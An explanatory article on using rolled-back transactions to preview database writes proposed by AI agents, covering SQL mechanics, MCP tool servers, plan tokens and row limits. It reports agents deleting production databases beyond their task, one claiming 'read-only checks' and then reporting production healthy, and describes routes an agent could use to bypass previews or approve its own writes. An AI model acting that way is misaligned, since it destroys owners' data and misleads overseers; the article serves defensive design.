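# Rolled-back transactions as previews of database writes by AI agents

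## What is a rolled-back preview of a database write?

A rolled-back preview is a way to see what a change to a database would do before deciding whether to keep it. A program opens a transaction, which is a group of statements that the database applies either completely or not at all. It runs the proposed change inside that transaction, records the effects, and then cancels the transaction, which restores the old data. A person reviews the record, or an automatic rule checks it. If the change passes, the program runs it again and keeps the result.

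People who repair data by hand have long opened a transaction before running a statement, looked at what it did, and rolled the transaction back if the result was wrong. Appwrite's *Transactions*, a guide from a database hosting company, calls this an effective safety net for maintenance work. The newer use is to check AI agents, where a language model writes the statement and the person responsible for the data may never have read the statement.

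The five lines below show the method in SQL, the language programs use to communicate with most databases. Suppose a company offers free trials and someone asks an agent to close the accounts whose trial has expired. The agent proposes the UPDATE in the second line. The code is for PostgreSQL, an open-source database. The PostgreSQL project (2026) released the current version, 19, on 19 November.

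```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed' WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01';
SELECT id, plan, status FROM accounts WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01';
ROLLBACK;
SELECT id, plan, status FROM accounts WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01';
```

BEGIN opens the transaction, and the UPDATE closes every account whose trial ended before 1 December 2026. The first SELECT reads the affected rows while the transaction is still open. ROLLBACK cancels the transaction, and the last SELECT reads the same rows. With three matching accounts, all open at the start, the two queries return the following.

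| id | plan | status before ROLLBACK | status after ROLLBACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trial | closed | open |
| 2 | paid | closed | open |
| 3 | paid | closed | open |

PostgreSQL runs the UPDATE without an error, but the condition also matches accounts 2 and 3, which belong to customers who once had a trial and now pay. The word "paid" in the output shows the mistake before any change becomes permanent.

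A rolled-back preview differs from two similar checks, planner estimates and rehearsals. The query planner, the part of a database that chooses how to carry out a statement, can estimate from stored statistics how many rows the statement will touch. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command prints this estimate without changing any data. A rehearsal runs the statement on a copy of the database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announced a service that does this for customers of the database-tool company Prisma. A rolled-back preview runs the statement on the live database, so its result is more exact than an estimate, but its side effects occur on the live system.

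### Transactions, isolation and old row versions

A transaction ends in either a commit or a rollback. PostgreSQL's *Glossary* defines a commit as finalising the transaction, which makes its changes visible to other transactions and guarantees that they last. A rollback discards the changes.

Most databases run a statement in a transaction even when nobody has explicitly started one. PostgreSQL's *BEGIN* describes autocommit as the default mode, in which each statement is its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. The first line of the example therefore matters most, because without it the UPDATE would be permanent before the first SELECT ran, and the ROLLBACK would have nothing to cancel.

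Anyone building a preview also has to know how the client software handles transactions automatically. PostgreSQL's tutorial warns that some client libraries send BEGIN and COMMIT on their own. Microsoft's SQL Server commits each statement separately by default, but it has a setting under which any data change opens a transaction that stays open until someone ends it. The Bit Bucket's *SQL* (2026), a blog post by a database consultant, complains that programs using the Java database interface JDBC often turn this setting on and then periodically commit the accumulated changes. A preview on such a connection could roll back earlier, unrelated work along with its own changes.

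If a statement fails inside the transaction, the preview returns an error message instead of rows. For example, if an UPDATE would push a balance below a permitted minimum, PostgreSQL reports the violated rule and then rejects every further statement, even a SELECT, until it receives ROLLBACK. The error is still useful to know about before the real attempt.

Isolation hides a transaction's uncommitted changes from other users. Loyola University Chicago's course notes *Transactions and Locking* demonstrate this by inserting a new employee, Ralph Wiggum, inside an open transaction. A query in the same transaction finds Ralph, but the same query in a second window doesn't find him unless the transaction commits. Similarly, the customers in the example could keep using their accounts while the accounts were closed inside the preview.

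Users can adjust how strictly a database separates transactions. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* (2026) covers three levels: Read Committed, Repeatable Read and Serializable. Under Read Committed, the default, each statement reads the data that other transactions had committed before it began, so two queries in one preview can return different results. Under Repeatable Read, all statements in a transaction use the same snapshot.

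A preview can block other sessions even though they can't see its changes. An UPDATE or DELETE locks every row it changes until the transaction ends, and any other session that tries to change one of those rows has to wait. A preview that changes three accounts and takes a few milliseconds won't disrupt anyone, but one that changes every account and stays open while a manager reviews it can bring an application to a halt.

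Sessions that only read usually do not wait, because of multiversion concurrency control (MVCC). interdb.jp's *Concurrency Control* explains that each write under MVCC creates a new version of the row and keeps the old one, and that the database picks the version that suits each reader. Under strict locking, a reader has to wait for the writer to finish.

What a rollback physically does depends on where the database keeps the old version of a row. PostgreSQL keeps old and new versions side by side in the table. According to an article on Habr, a site for programmers, ROLLBACK marks the transaction as aborted, and later queries check the mark and skip the versions it wrote. This makes a rollback as quick as a commit but leaves those versions in the table. Oracle and InnoDB, the standard storage engine of MySQL, change the row itself and save the earlier values in an undo log, which a rollback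 uses to restore them one change at a time.

In a rolled-back preview, the database executes the write in full. It writes the rows, takes the locks and runs any triggers (code that it starts automatically when a table changes), just as it would for a write that someone meant to keep. ROLLBACK then reverses only what the transaction controls. Most of the method's limits follow from these two facts. Appwrite describes a transaction as a private draft of the database that only one connection can see, which helps newcomers understand visibility but is misleading about the work the database does.

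Whether a write can be rolled back also depends on the kind of statement. A transaction can generally undo data manipulation language (DML) statements, which change rows (INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE). Data definition language (DDL) statements change the schema, the structure of tables and columns (CREATE, ALTER and DROP). Whether a transaction can undo these depends on the database, and some databases commit the transaction automatically when they receive one.

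### Why agents make previews attractive

An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools. The model produces a request, such as a SQL statement and the name of the tool that should run it. A program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. The tool server is the program between the agent and the database. It offers the tools, holds the database connection and passes the SQL along, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Since every statement sent with these tools goes through the tool server, a developer can make the server preview each write, even if the agent doesn't ask for a preview.

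The argument for previewing a write is that a database can't check whether the write does what the person who set the task wanted. Before and during execution, the database checks that the statement is grammatical, that the tables and columns exist, that the user has permission, and that the new data obeys the declared rules. An agent that writes fluent SQL will pass all of these checks and can still close paying customers' accounts by mistake.

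Someone reading the code can easily miss this sort of error, because it depends on how the statement matches the data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, quotes David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit on AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's own system. The code might have passed a quick review, and it would have taken down the production database, which the live service runs on. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". A tired reviewer can check a list of three accounts, two of them marked "paid", much more easily than the condition that selected them.

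Fixed rules catch some bad writes with less effort than a preview. A DELETE without a WHERE clause empties the entire table. Madden calls this the classic data wipe by an agent, and Prisma 8 can reject such a statement before it runs. The same rule would allow the UPDATE in the example because it has a WHERE clause, but the clause is wrong, and somebody has to look at the rows to find that out.

### Two deletions of 2026, and whether a preview could have shown them

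In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had been working on a credential mismatch, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

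The hosting provider, Railway, explained how the deletion happened in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call volumeDelete, a function in Railway's API that deleted the storage volume holding the database. The token was valid for the customer's whole account, and the function took effect immediately, although users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

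No SQL preview could have shown this deletion, because the command went to the hosting company, not the database, so there was no SQL statement to run and roll back. The same is true of a loss Nolan reports from earlier in the year, when Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code erased the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live environment, including the network, the services and years of course data. Narrower permissions, or a delay before deletion like the one Railway has since added, could have helped in both cases.

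The second deletion is more instructive because it went through SQL. In *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* (July 2026), Wisp, a company that sells blogging software, described how Claude Code emptied its PostgreSQL database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a schema. The command needs a "shadow database", a disposable database that Prisma wipes and rebuilds from the project's history of schema changes. The agent entered the production database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma wiped the production database.

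Wisp's engineers reconstructed the event from PostgreSQL's internal statistics and the agent's saved transcript. The statistics showed that the tables were new and that hardly any rows had been deleted, so the command had dropped the tables and recreated them. Just before the command, the agent had written "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Just after it, the agent reported that production was completely healthy. The first returning user received a new, empty account 72 seconds after the command ran.

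A preview of the SQL that Prisma sent could in principle have exposed the damage, because PostgreSQL can roll back a DROP TABLE. The record would have listed the missing tables, and the rollback would have restored them. But the agent submitted a shell command, and Prisma opened its own connection with owner-level credentials from a forgotten settings file, so even a perfect preview function on a tool server would not have received the SQL. An optional preview would also have been of little use, because the agent had classed the command as harmless.

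According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a different developer's agent made the same mistake on 28 July 2026. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, passed a production address to the same Prisma command in the same way and dropped all 22 tables of a personal project. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

Madden traces most data loss caused by agents to a handful of such schema commands. Prisma has a commercial interest in that diagnosis, but the cases reported in 2026 fit it reasonably well, and they offer little support for previews. Those cases are probably a skewed sample, because an emptied database makes the news, while an UPDATE that closes two hundred wrong accounts may go unnoticed for weeks. A preview is most useful for these less visible errors, provided that the agent can reach the database only through the tool that runs the preview.

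## How does an agent's database tool run a preview?

A tool server can run a whole preview within one tool call. The agent sends a proposed write, and the server runs it, rolls it back, and then replies. One well-documented example is *sw-postgres-mcp* (2026), an open-source project for PostgreSQL by a developer with the username jpka.

The server gives the agent eight tools. Three are read-only and list the tables, run queries and fetch the planner's estimates. Four propose writes and always roll them back: `delete_rows`, `insert_rows`, `update_rows` and `run_migration`, which handles schema changes. The remaining tool, `execute_plan`, is the only one that commits, and it accepts only writes the server has already previewed.

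### From request to commit

Suppose an agent wants to delete the customers who last logged in before 2025. The procedure has seven steps.

1. The agent calls `delete_rows` with the condition, its parameters and a reason. The server checks that the table is on a list of writable tables, which is empty by default. It also rejects a DELETE or UPDATE without a WHERE clause, unless the agent sets a flag to confirm that it means the whole table.
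2. The server takes one connection from its pool of write connections. By default, no statement on it may run for longer than 10 seconds.
3. The server sends BEGIN and then the real DELETE, with a RETURNING clause that makes PostgreSQL send back the deleted rows.
4. The server counts the rows, keeps a sample of them and sends ROLLBACK.
5. If the count is not too high, the server issues a plan token and returns it to the agent with the count and the sample.
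6. The agent calls `execute_plan` with the token, the statement and the parameters. If the write needs approval, this call waits until a person decides.
7. The server checks that the request matches the preview, runs the statement again in a new transaction and commits.

In SQL, steps 2 to 4 look roughly like this:

```sql
SET statement_timeout = '10s';
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2025-01-01' RETURNING *;
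ROLLBACK;
```

An approved write therefore runs twice. The server could run it once by keeping the first transaction open and committing it after the person agrees, but the deleted rows would then stay locked during the whole review. Running the statement twice keeps the locks brief, although the data can change between the two runs.

jpka chose a real run over the planner's estimate because the row count decides whether a person has to look at the write. The planner's statistics may be out of date, especially after a large import. If it guessed 80 rows for a statement that really deletes 40,000, the write would pass a limit of 100 without anyone seeing it.

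### Separate roles for reading and writing

The server connects to PostgreSQL under two roles, which are database users with their own permissions. Its reading tools use a role that can only run SELECT, while its writing tools use one that can also change data. If the agent sends a DELETE through the query tool, PostgreSQL itself rejects the statement.

A server could instead inspect the SQL text to decide whether a statement writes. jpka uses such a check only as an extra layer, because some writes look like reads. The following statement ends in a SELECT, but it deletes every customer:

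```sql
WITH x AS (DELETE FROM customers RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM x;
```

The two roles restrict only the connections that the server opens, so an agent could bypass them with credentials left in a file, as in the Wisp case. jpka's sample configuration keeps the write role's password in an ordinary file on the machine where the agent runs. A coding agent that can read this file could connect to the database directly and skip the preview.

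### How a plan token ties the commit to the preview

A plan token is an identifier that ties a later commit to one previewed statement and its parameters. If the token were only a random number, it would show only that some preview had taken place, so an agent could preview a narrow deletion and then commit a much broader one with the same token.

The server prevents this with SHA-256, a standard function that turns text of any length into a 256-bit number called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. During the preview, the server hashes the statement and its parameter list. When the agent calls `execute_plan`, the server hashes what the agent has sent and, if the two hashes differ, stops before running anything.

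The fingerprint has to include the parameters because the agent sends them separately from the statement. The text `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < $1` is the same whether `$1` stands for 1 January 2025 or 1 January 2026, but the later date could match thousands more customers.

Each token works once and expires after 60 seconds by default. The fingerprint covers the request but not the data, so the server separately checks whether an UPDATE or DELETE still matches the same rows.

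### Row limits and a worked example

What happens after a preview of a data change depends on how many rows the write affects. The agent can commit a write of up to 100 rows immediately, without approval. A write of 101 to 10,000 rows needs a person's approval. Above 10,000 rows, the server issues no token, and nobody can approve the write. The operator can change both limits.

jpka supplies demonstration data for an invented online shop with 50,000 customers. Of these, 40,000 last logged in before 2025. They include a small group of eight test customers with 320 orders between them.

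Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old test accounts, and the agent proposes deleting every customer who last logged in before 2025. In the preview, PostgreSQL deletes 40,000 rows and then restores them. The server returns an error because the count is above 10,000, so the agent has to narrow the statement. It adds a condition that selects only the test group, and the new preview deletes and restores only eight customers. The agent can now commit the deletion without asking anyone.

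The table shows how the default limits apply to this and some other requests, assuming that no other rule in the database blocks them.

| Request | Rows counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all inactive customers | 40,000 | Rejected |
| Delete all cancelled orders | 13,200 | Rejected |
| Delete the test group's orders | 320 | A person must approve |
| Delete the test group's customers | 8 | The agent can commit |
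| Add a column to the customers table | 0 | A person must approve |

The limit of 10,000 worked here because the agent's mistake was large, but the UPDATE that closed two paying customers' accounts along with an expired trial affected only three rows. Under the default settings, no person would have to review it. The agent would receive sample rows containing the word "paid", but it would have to notice the problem itself. An operator who wants a person to review every change can set the lower limit to zero.

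An agent can also get around the limits without meaning to. The server counts each statement separately, so an agent that responds to the error by deleting customers in batches of 100 could remove all 40,000 in 400 steps without any approval. A running total for each table or each hour would prevent this, but jpka doesn't describe one.

A preview can also miss rows deleted from related tables. Orders normally refer to customers through a foreign key, a rule that every order must belong to an existing customer. Some foreign keys make PostgreSQL delete a customer's orders along with the customer. Deleting eight test customers would then also delete 320 orders, but RETURNING lists only the customers. The server would count eight rows and let the agent commit.

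Other foreign keys block the deletion of customers while the orders exist, so the agent would have to delete the orders first. But the server allows only one statement per preview, and previewing the orders' deletion restores them afterward, so a preview of the customers' deletion would still fail. A person would have to approve the permanent loss of the orders before anyone could see whether the customers' deletion works. jpka lists the server's inability to preview two related writes and submit them for approval as one unit among the project's limitations.

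### Why the agent has no tool for approving

The agent that proposes a write shouldn't be able to approve it, so the server offers no tool for approval. Instead, a person approves or rejects each write on a small web page that opens only on the server's own computer. The page shows the statement, the agent's reason, the row count and the sample rows. A person who rejects a write can give a reason, which the server passes to the agent so it can revise the statement.

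In early versions, the page accepted approvals from any program on the computer that had the plan token, which the preview returns to the agent. A coding agent with command-line access could therefore have approved its own write with a single web request. *sw-postgres-mcp*, a listing by the package-security company Socket, shows version 0.3.1 with an update on 15 August 2026, and that version still has this flaw. Since version 0.4.0, the page has required a separate secret, which the server prints once when it starts. An agent that can read the server's log could presumably still find the secret.

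Every schema change needs approval, whatever its row count. RETURNING doesn't work with DDL, so the server reports zero rows for a DROP TABLE even if the table holds millions. jpka points out that a change with a count of zero can be the most destructive operation the server runs. The rule is hard-coded, so the agent can't switch it off and a badly chosen row limit doesn't affect it.

For a schema change, the reviewer sees the statement and the name of the table or index but no sample rows. The preview shows that the statement runs without an error. The reviewer has to query the table separately to find out how much data a DROP TABLE would destroy.

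### Other small tool servers

Several other projects use the same method but differ in who can authorize the commit. In *mutation_dry_run*, Teja-sudo describes a PostgreSQL tool that runs an INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE, rolls it back and returns exact row counts, data from before and after, and up to 20 sample rows. If the statement fails, the agent receives PostgreSQL's error code and the name of the violated rule. A companion tool, `mutation_preview`, only estimates the number of rows. The dry run's description advises the agent to use it before committing but mentions no token that would force the agent to do so.

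*Safe database access for AI agents* (its-a-new-world, 2026) announced mcp-sql in June. The tool offers previews as an optional mode. Its server works out which permissions a statement needs and asks the user for any the agent lacks. This lets a person decide on sensitive writes, but a preview can inform that decision only if somebody has run one.

Brandon Ta's guard for SQLite, a database that stores everything in one file, previews writes by default. According to Glama's *sqlite-guard-mcp*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, the guard rolls back every write unless the agent repeats the call with `confirm: true`. The agent gives this confirmation itself, so the guard doesn't make it wait for a person's approval. The guard also copies the whole database before each commit, so a mistake that the preview didn't reveal can be undone. Such copies are practical for a small SQLite file but much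 less so for a large production database.

possibly6, in *Safe Migrations MCP*, uses a token with a SHA-256 fingerprint, much like jpka's, but the agent receives the token immediately after the dry run and can pass it back on its own. possibly6 acknowledges that human review depends on the confirmation prompt in the agent's client, such as Claude Code. If the user has told the client to approve all tool calls automatically, nobody reviews the write.

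These are small projects. Socket counted 312 weekly downloads and one maintainer for sw-postgres-mcp, and mcp-sql had no stars and seven commits on GitHub when its developer announced it. jpka's tests run against a live PostgreSQL database and cover expired tokens, altered statements and both row limits, but they don't show how the server performs over months of production use.

### The same idea in PostgREST and Supabase

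PostgREST, a widely used program that turns a PostgreSQL database into a web API, has a similar feature. It runs each request in its own transaction. When a client adds the header `Prefer: tx=rollback`, PostgREST carries out the write, returns the resulting rows if the client asks for them, and rolls back. PostgREST's *Transactions* recommends rolling back for testing.

This feature is off by default. PostgREST's *Configuration* lists four values for the setting that controls it, `db-tx-end`:

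| Value | Without a `tx` preference | Can the client choose? |
|---|---|---|
| `commit` (default) | Commit | No |
| `commit-allow-override` | Commit | Yes |
| `rollback` | Roll back | No |
| `rollback-allow-override` | Roll back | Yes |

The default is dangerous for anyone who sends the rollback header without checking the setting. According to PostgREST's *Prefer Header*, the server ignores preferences that it can't fulfil unless the client asks for strict handling. PostgREST's own tests for the older version 9.0.1, available on the package archive Hackage, show that a request for a rollback commits its changes when the setting doesn't let clients choose. The only sign is a missing `Preference-Applied` header in the response, which the client receives after the write is permanent.

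For an agent, `rollback-allow-override` is the safest value. If a header goes missing under this setting, PostgREST discards a write that someone wanted to keep, which is much easier to repair than committing a write that someone only wanted to preview. The setting applies to the whole PostgREST server, so a company would probably run a separate server for its agents.

PostgREST can also limit how many rows a request changes. If a client sends `max-affected=10` with strict handling, PostgREST rejects a DELETE that matches 14 rows. Without strict handling, it ignores the limit.

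Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, has a `.rollback()` method in its JavaScript client that sends PostgREST's rollback header. A developer adds it to a request to see what an insert would return without saving the row. Supabase's *JavaScript* reference describes this as a dry run that covers only the one request. The method depends on the same server setting as the header. Developers should try it on an unimportant row first.

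### Why BEGIN and ROLLBACK fail as separate tool calls

Many tool servers offer no preview, only a general tool that runs SQL. An agent might try to build its own preview by calling this tool three times, with BEGIN, then the UPDATE, then ROLLBACK, but this can make the UPDATE permanent.

The usual cause is a connection pool. Opening a database connection is slow, so programs keep several open and use one for each piece of work. A transaction belongs to a single connection. If the server takes a connection from the pool for every tool call, the three statements can run on three different connections.

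| Tool call | Connection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | A | Opens a transaction on A |
| UPDATE | B | Commits at once, because B has no open transaction |
| ROLLBACK | C | Cancels nothing, and PostgreSQL only gives a warning |

Connection A may also return to the pool with its transaction still open. The next program to borrow it could then make a change that never becomes permanent. The manual for node-postgres, a common PostgreSQL library for JavaScript, tells developers to use the same client for every statement in a transaction and never to run transactions through the pool's query function.

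*Transactions on LiveSQL* (McDonald, 2025) gives the clearest documented case, though it didn't involve an agent. McDonald ran several statements on LiveSQL, Oracle's website for trying out SQL. When he ran them together as a script, the ROLLBACK cancelled the INSERT and left the table empty. When he ran them one at a time, the website committed the INSERT as soon as it finished, so the ROLLBACK, which ran in a new session, had no effect. A tool server that treats each call as a separate piece of work would also commit the INSERT before the ROLLBACK could cancel it.

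A failure of this kind can be hard to notice. Tabularis' *We Accidentally Ran One SQL Script Across Multiple Database Connections* describes a bug in a program for working with databases. A user's script should have created 144 rows in a MySQL table, but it created 83, some of them duplicates, and the program showed no useful error. The program had sent the script's statements at the same time over a pool of up to ten connections. Sending them one after another would have fixed the order, but they could still have run on different connections. The developers fixed this by holding one connection for the whole script. They warn that a lightly used pool may keep returning the same connection, so code without this fix can pass every test during development and fail later under load.

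Some tool servers would break a preview that the agent runs itself, even with a single connection, because they commit after every call. Glama publishes the source code of a MySQL server that does this. For each write, the server takes a connection from the pool, begins a transaction, runs the statement, commits and returns the connection. It rolls back only if the statement fails. The write is already committed when the agent reads the result, so sending ROLLBACK doesn't undo it.

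A user of Baserow, an online database with a built-in MCP server, reported a related fault in *MCP Server type issue for single/multi select*. In version 2.2.2, the tool for creating rows returned an error each time but kept the new row, so an agent could not take the error to mean that nothing had changed. Four retries produced four duplicates. According to the user, the tool inserted the row in autocommit mode, outside any transaction, so the row remained when a later step failed.

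One of two ways to fix the problem is to put the whole transaction into a single call. The hosting company Neon, whose code also appears on Glama, offers one tool for single statements and another for several statements in one transaction. The documentation of DBHub, another server listed on Glama, shows BEGIN and ROLLBACK in one call. That works, but the agent has to remember to include ROLLBACK every time, whereas sw-postgres-mcp adds it automatically.

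The other solution is to give the transaction an identifier that the agent passes with each call. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes this approach for Spanner, Google's distributed database. The agent specifies the session and the transaction each time it runs SQL, and it has to call a separate tool to commit. Google's tool for Cloud SQL, its hosted MySQL and PostgreSQL service, has no such identifier, but it accepts several statements in one call.

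Identifiers suit longer tasks in which the agent needs to read the result of one statement before it writes the next. They also keep the transaction open and its locks held while the model decides what to do. If the agent stops halfway, the server has to clean up. One small project on Glama rolls back all open transactions when it shuts down. A preview of one statement doesn't need an identifier, because the server can run the statement and roll it back before replying to the agent.

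## What can be measured before the rollback?

After a write runs and before ROLLBACK, a tool server can read the number of affected rows, fetch those rows and run further queries. If the write fails, the server gets an error message instead. Each of these leaves something out, so a preview that relies on only one of them can make a harmful write look safe.

### EXPLAIN and EXPLAIN ANALYZE

EXPLAIN takes the least computation of any check because it doesn't run the statement. The planner bases its row estimate on statistics from a random sample of the table, so the estimate can be badly wrong if the data has changed since the last sample.

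jpka's example of an estimate of 80 rows for a DELETE that removes 40,000 could arise as follows. A shop has 10,000 customers, and the statistics show that 16 of them, or 0.16%, last logged in before 2025. The shop then imports 40,000 customers from an old system, none of whom has logged in since 2024. PostgreSQL can tell from the size of the table that it now holds about 50,000 rows, but it still applies the old percentage:

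0.16% × 50,000 = 80 rows

The DELETE would actually remove 40,016 rows. According to PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* documentation, a background process normally refreshes the statistics, but someone may need to run ANALYZE by hand after a large change.

The planner's row estimates can be wrong even with fresh statistics. jpka also mentions related conditions, which the planner treats as independent by default. Suppose 10% of 50,000 customers live in France and 2% live in Paris. For a query that requires both, the planner multiplies the percentages and expects 100 rows, but all 1,000 Parisians match.

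Unlike plain EXPLAIN, EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement and prints the actual row counts and times next to the estimates. An agent that uses it to check a DELETE will therefore delete the rows. If the data should not change, the PostgreSQL documentation recommends sending BEGIN first and ROLLBACK afterward, which turns the command into a rolled-back preview.

The output is easy to misread because its top line counts the rows that the update step passes on, and an UPDATE that doesn't return its rows passes on none. PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* includes an UPDATE of 100 rows, run and rolled back in this way. The top line shows 0 rows, and only the line below shows 100. A tool that read only the top line would report that such writes affect no rows.

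EXPLAIN ANALYZE also discards any rows the statement returns, and its measurements can slow the statement. It helps a developer see why a write is slow, but a reviewer who wants to know what the write changes needs to run the statement without it.

### What the affected-row count includes

When a DELETE removes eight rows, PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 8`. The count comes from running the statement, so it doesn't depend on statistics, but databases differ in what they count.

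Suppose an UPDATE sets eight accounts to closed, but five were closed already. PostgreSQL reports eight rows. Raudsepp pointed out in *Document DELETE/UPDATE command tag vs triggers* that its count includes matched rows whose values stay the same, but can be lower than the number of matched rows if a trigger suppresses some of the changes. MySQL counts matched and changed rows separately, so its command-line client would show eight matched and three changed. By default, MySQL gives programs the number of changed rows, but a connection option switches this to the number of matched rows. A tool server with a limit of five rows would therefore allow this UPDATE under the default setting and block it under the other.

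The count also omits rows deleted by a foreign key cascade. Moller (2011), in *Re: psql reports back wrong number of affected rows*, described a table of issues in which each issue could have a parent. Deleting one issue also deleted its five children from the same table, but PostgreSQL reported `DELETE 1`. Tom Lane, a longtime PostgreSQL developer, answered that the count excludes the effects of a cascade.

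### Seeing the rows with RETURNING and OUTPUT

A count can't show whether the right rows changed, so a preview also needs the rows themselves. In PostgreSQL, adding RETURNING to an INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE or MERGE statement returns data from the rows it modifies. According to PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows*, an UPDATE returns the new values by default and a DELETE returns the deleted row's values.

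New values alone can hide a mistake. If every returned account has the status "closed", the reviewer can't tell which accounts were open before and which were suspended because of fraud. PostgreSQL 18 introduced a way to request both versions, which Crunchy Data's *Postgres 18* calls a small feature that is invaluable in the right situation. For the expired trials, the statement would be:

```sql
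UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed'
WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01'
RETURNING id, plan, old.status AS status_before, new.status AS status_after;
```

The old values are normally empty for an INSERT and the new values for a DELETE, but the exceptions are useful in a preview. An INSERT with an ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE clause overwrites a row if its key already exists, and RETURNING then shows the old values. An agent that means to add 50 products can see that 12 of them would replace existing ones. Some databases have a rule that turns a DELETE into an UPDATE that only marks the row as deleted. RETURNING can then show the new values, so the reviewer learns that the row would stay in the table.

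A separate SELECT after the write may miss the rows that the write changed. If an agent moves every account on the "trial" plan to the "free" plan, a query for trial accounts returns nothing afterward. RETURNING avoids this problem because it returns values from the rows that the statement changed.

RETURNING shows each row with any changes made by triggers that run before PostgreSQL writes it. A trigger that runs afterward can change the row again, and only a later SELECT will show that change.

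SQL Server has a similar clause, OUTPUT, which labels the old values `deleted` and the new ones `inserted`. It collects the values before the table's ordinary triggers run. If the table has an active trigger for that kind of write, the statement can't return the rows directly to the client and has to store them with OUTPUT INTO. A table variable, which holds rows only while a script runs, is a good place for them because it keeps its contents after a rollback.

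In a database without such a clause, the tool server can save the keys of the matching rows before the write and use them to read the rows afterward.

### Finding what a cascade deletes

Like RETURNING, OUTPUT lists only rows from the table named in the statement, so neither clause would show the 320 orders that a cascade deletes along with the eight test customers in jpka's shop. If deleting an order also deletes its items, the cascade would delete about 512 items too, based on the shop's average of 1.6 items per order.

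PostgreSQL keeps statistics that can reveal the other deletions. PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System* describes a view, `pg_stat_xact_user_tables`, that counts what the current transaction has done to each table so far. A preview can query it just before the rollback:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE segment = 'test_tenant' RETURNING *;
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
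FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
ROLLBACK;
```

The DELETE returns eight customers. The second query should return:

| Table | Inserted | Updated | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| orders | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| order_items | 0 | 0 | 512 |

The write deletes 840 rows, 105 times the count in the first result. A server that applied its approval limit to this total would send the deletion to a person for approval.

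The view also shows writes by triggers, such as a new row in a log table, so nobody has to know in advance which tables to check. It counts operations, so a row that changes twice counts twice. It doesn't count rows removed by dropping or truncating a table as deletions, which is why Wisp's statistics showed hardly any deletions after the agent had emptied the database.

The numbers can also include changes from earlier transactions. Kobau (2026), in *BUG #19439*, inserted one row in each of two transactions on PostgreSQL 18.0, and the view showed two inserts during the second one. In the same thread, the contributor Xuneng Zhou reproduced the error and traced it to how PostgreSQL stores the counts. Each connection collects its own counts and transfers them to shared memory between transactions, but usually no more than once a second. Until then, the view adds the old counts to the new ones.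 Kobau had sent both transactions in a single string, so the connection could not transfer the first count before the second transaction began.

A busy tool server could probably hit the same problem if it previews two writes on one connection within a second. Zhou's proposed patch records the counts at the start of each transaction and subtracts them. The patch was still waiting for review in mid-2026, according to Zhou's 2026 entry in PostgreSQL's list of proposed changes. A tool server can do the same subtraction by reading the view right after BEGIN and again after the write.

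Another method, which also works in other databases, is to count the rows in each related table before and after the write. *Re: count on cascading deletes*, a reply on a PostgreSQL mailing list, suggests saving such counts and comparing them after the deletion. In the example, the number of orders would fall from 60,000 to 59,680.

In PostgreSQL, such a preview should run under Repeatable Read so that both counts use the same snapshot. Under Read Committed, five new orders from other customers between the two counts would make a loss of 320 orders look like 315.

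Row counts also miss changes that leave the number of rows the same. According to another reply in that thread, a foreign key can set the reference to NULL, the database's marker for a missing value, instead of cascading. Deleting the eight customers would then leave all 60,000 orders in place, but 320 of them would no longer be linked to a customer. The statistics view would show this as 320 updates.

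### Why a sample can miss the wrong rows

Preview tools usually return a sample of the affected rows because a reviewer can't read thousands of them. Suppose the UPDATE on expired trials matches 400 accounts, and eight of them belong to paying customers. A random sample of ten accounts has about an 82% chance of missing all eight. The sample would need about 125 accounts to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

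The first ten rows may be worse than a random sample. PostgreSQL returns rows in the order it processes them, which often follows their position in the table. If the company only recently began converting trials into paid plans, the paying customers may all be near the end of the table, and the first ten rows would include none of them.

Grouping the affected rows works better when the reviewer knows which column matters. PostgreSQL can run the UPDATE and summarize its result in one statement:

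```sql
WITH changed AS (
  UPDATE accounts SET status = 'closed'
  WHERE trial_ends < DATE '2026-12-01'
  RETURNING plan
)
SELECT plan, count(*) FROM changed GROUP BY plan;
```

The result has two lines, one for the 392 accounts on the trial plan and one for the eight on the paid plan. The reviewer sees the mistake without reading individual accounts. But somebody has to think of grouping by plan, and this summary would not show a mistake about accounts under a legal hold. A tool server could group by every column that has only a few different values, and show the smallest and largest values of dates and amounts.

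Totals and averages can reveal errors that a row count misses. If an agent means to raise prices by 10% but multiplies them by 10, the number of rows is correct, but comparing the average price before and after the write shows the mistake.

### Errors reveal only the rules in the schema

When a write breaks a schema rule, PostgreSQL stops at the first violation. If an agent inserts 500 rows and 40 of them have an invalid date, the preview shows only the first error. The agent may need many attempts to find the rest.

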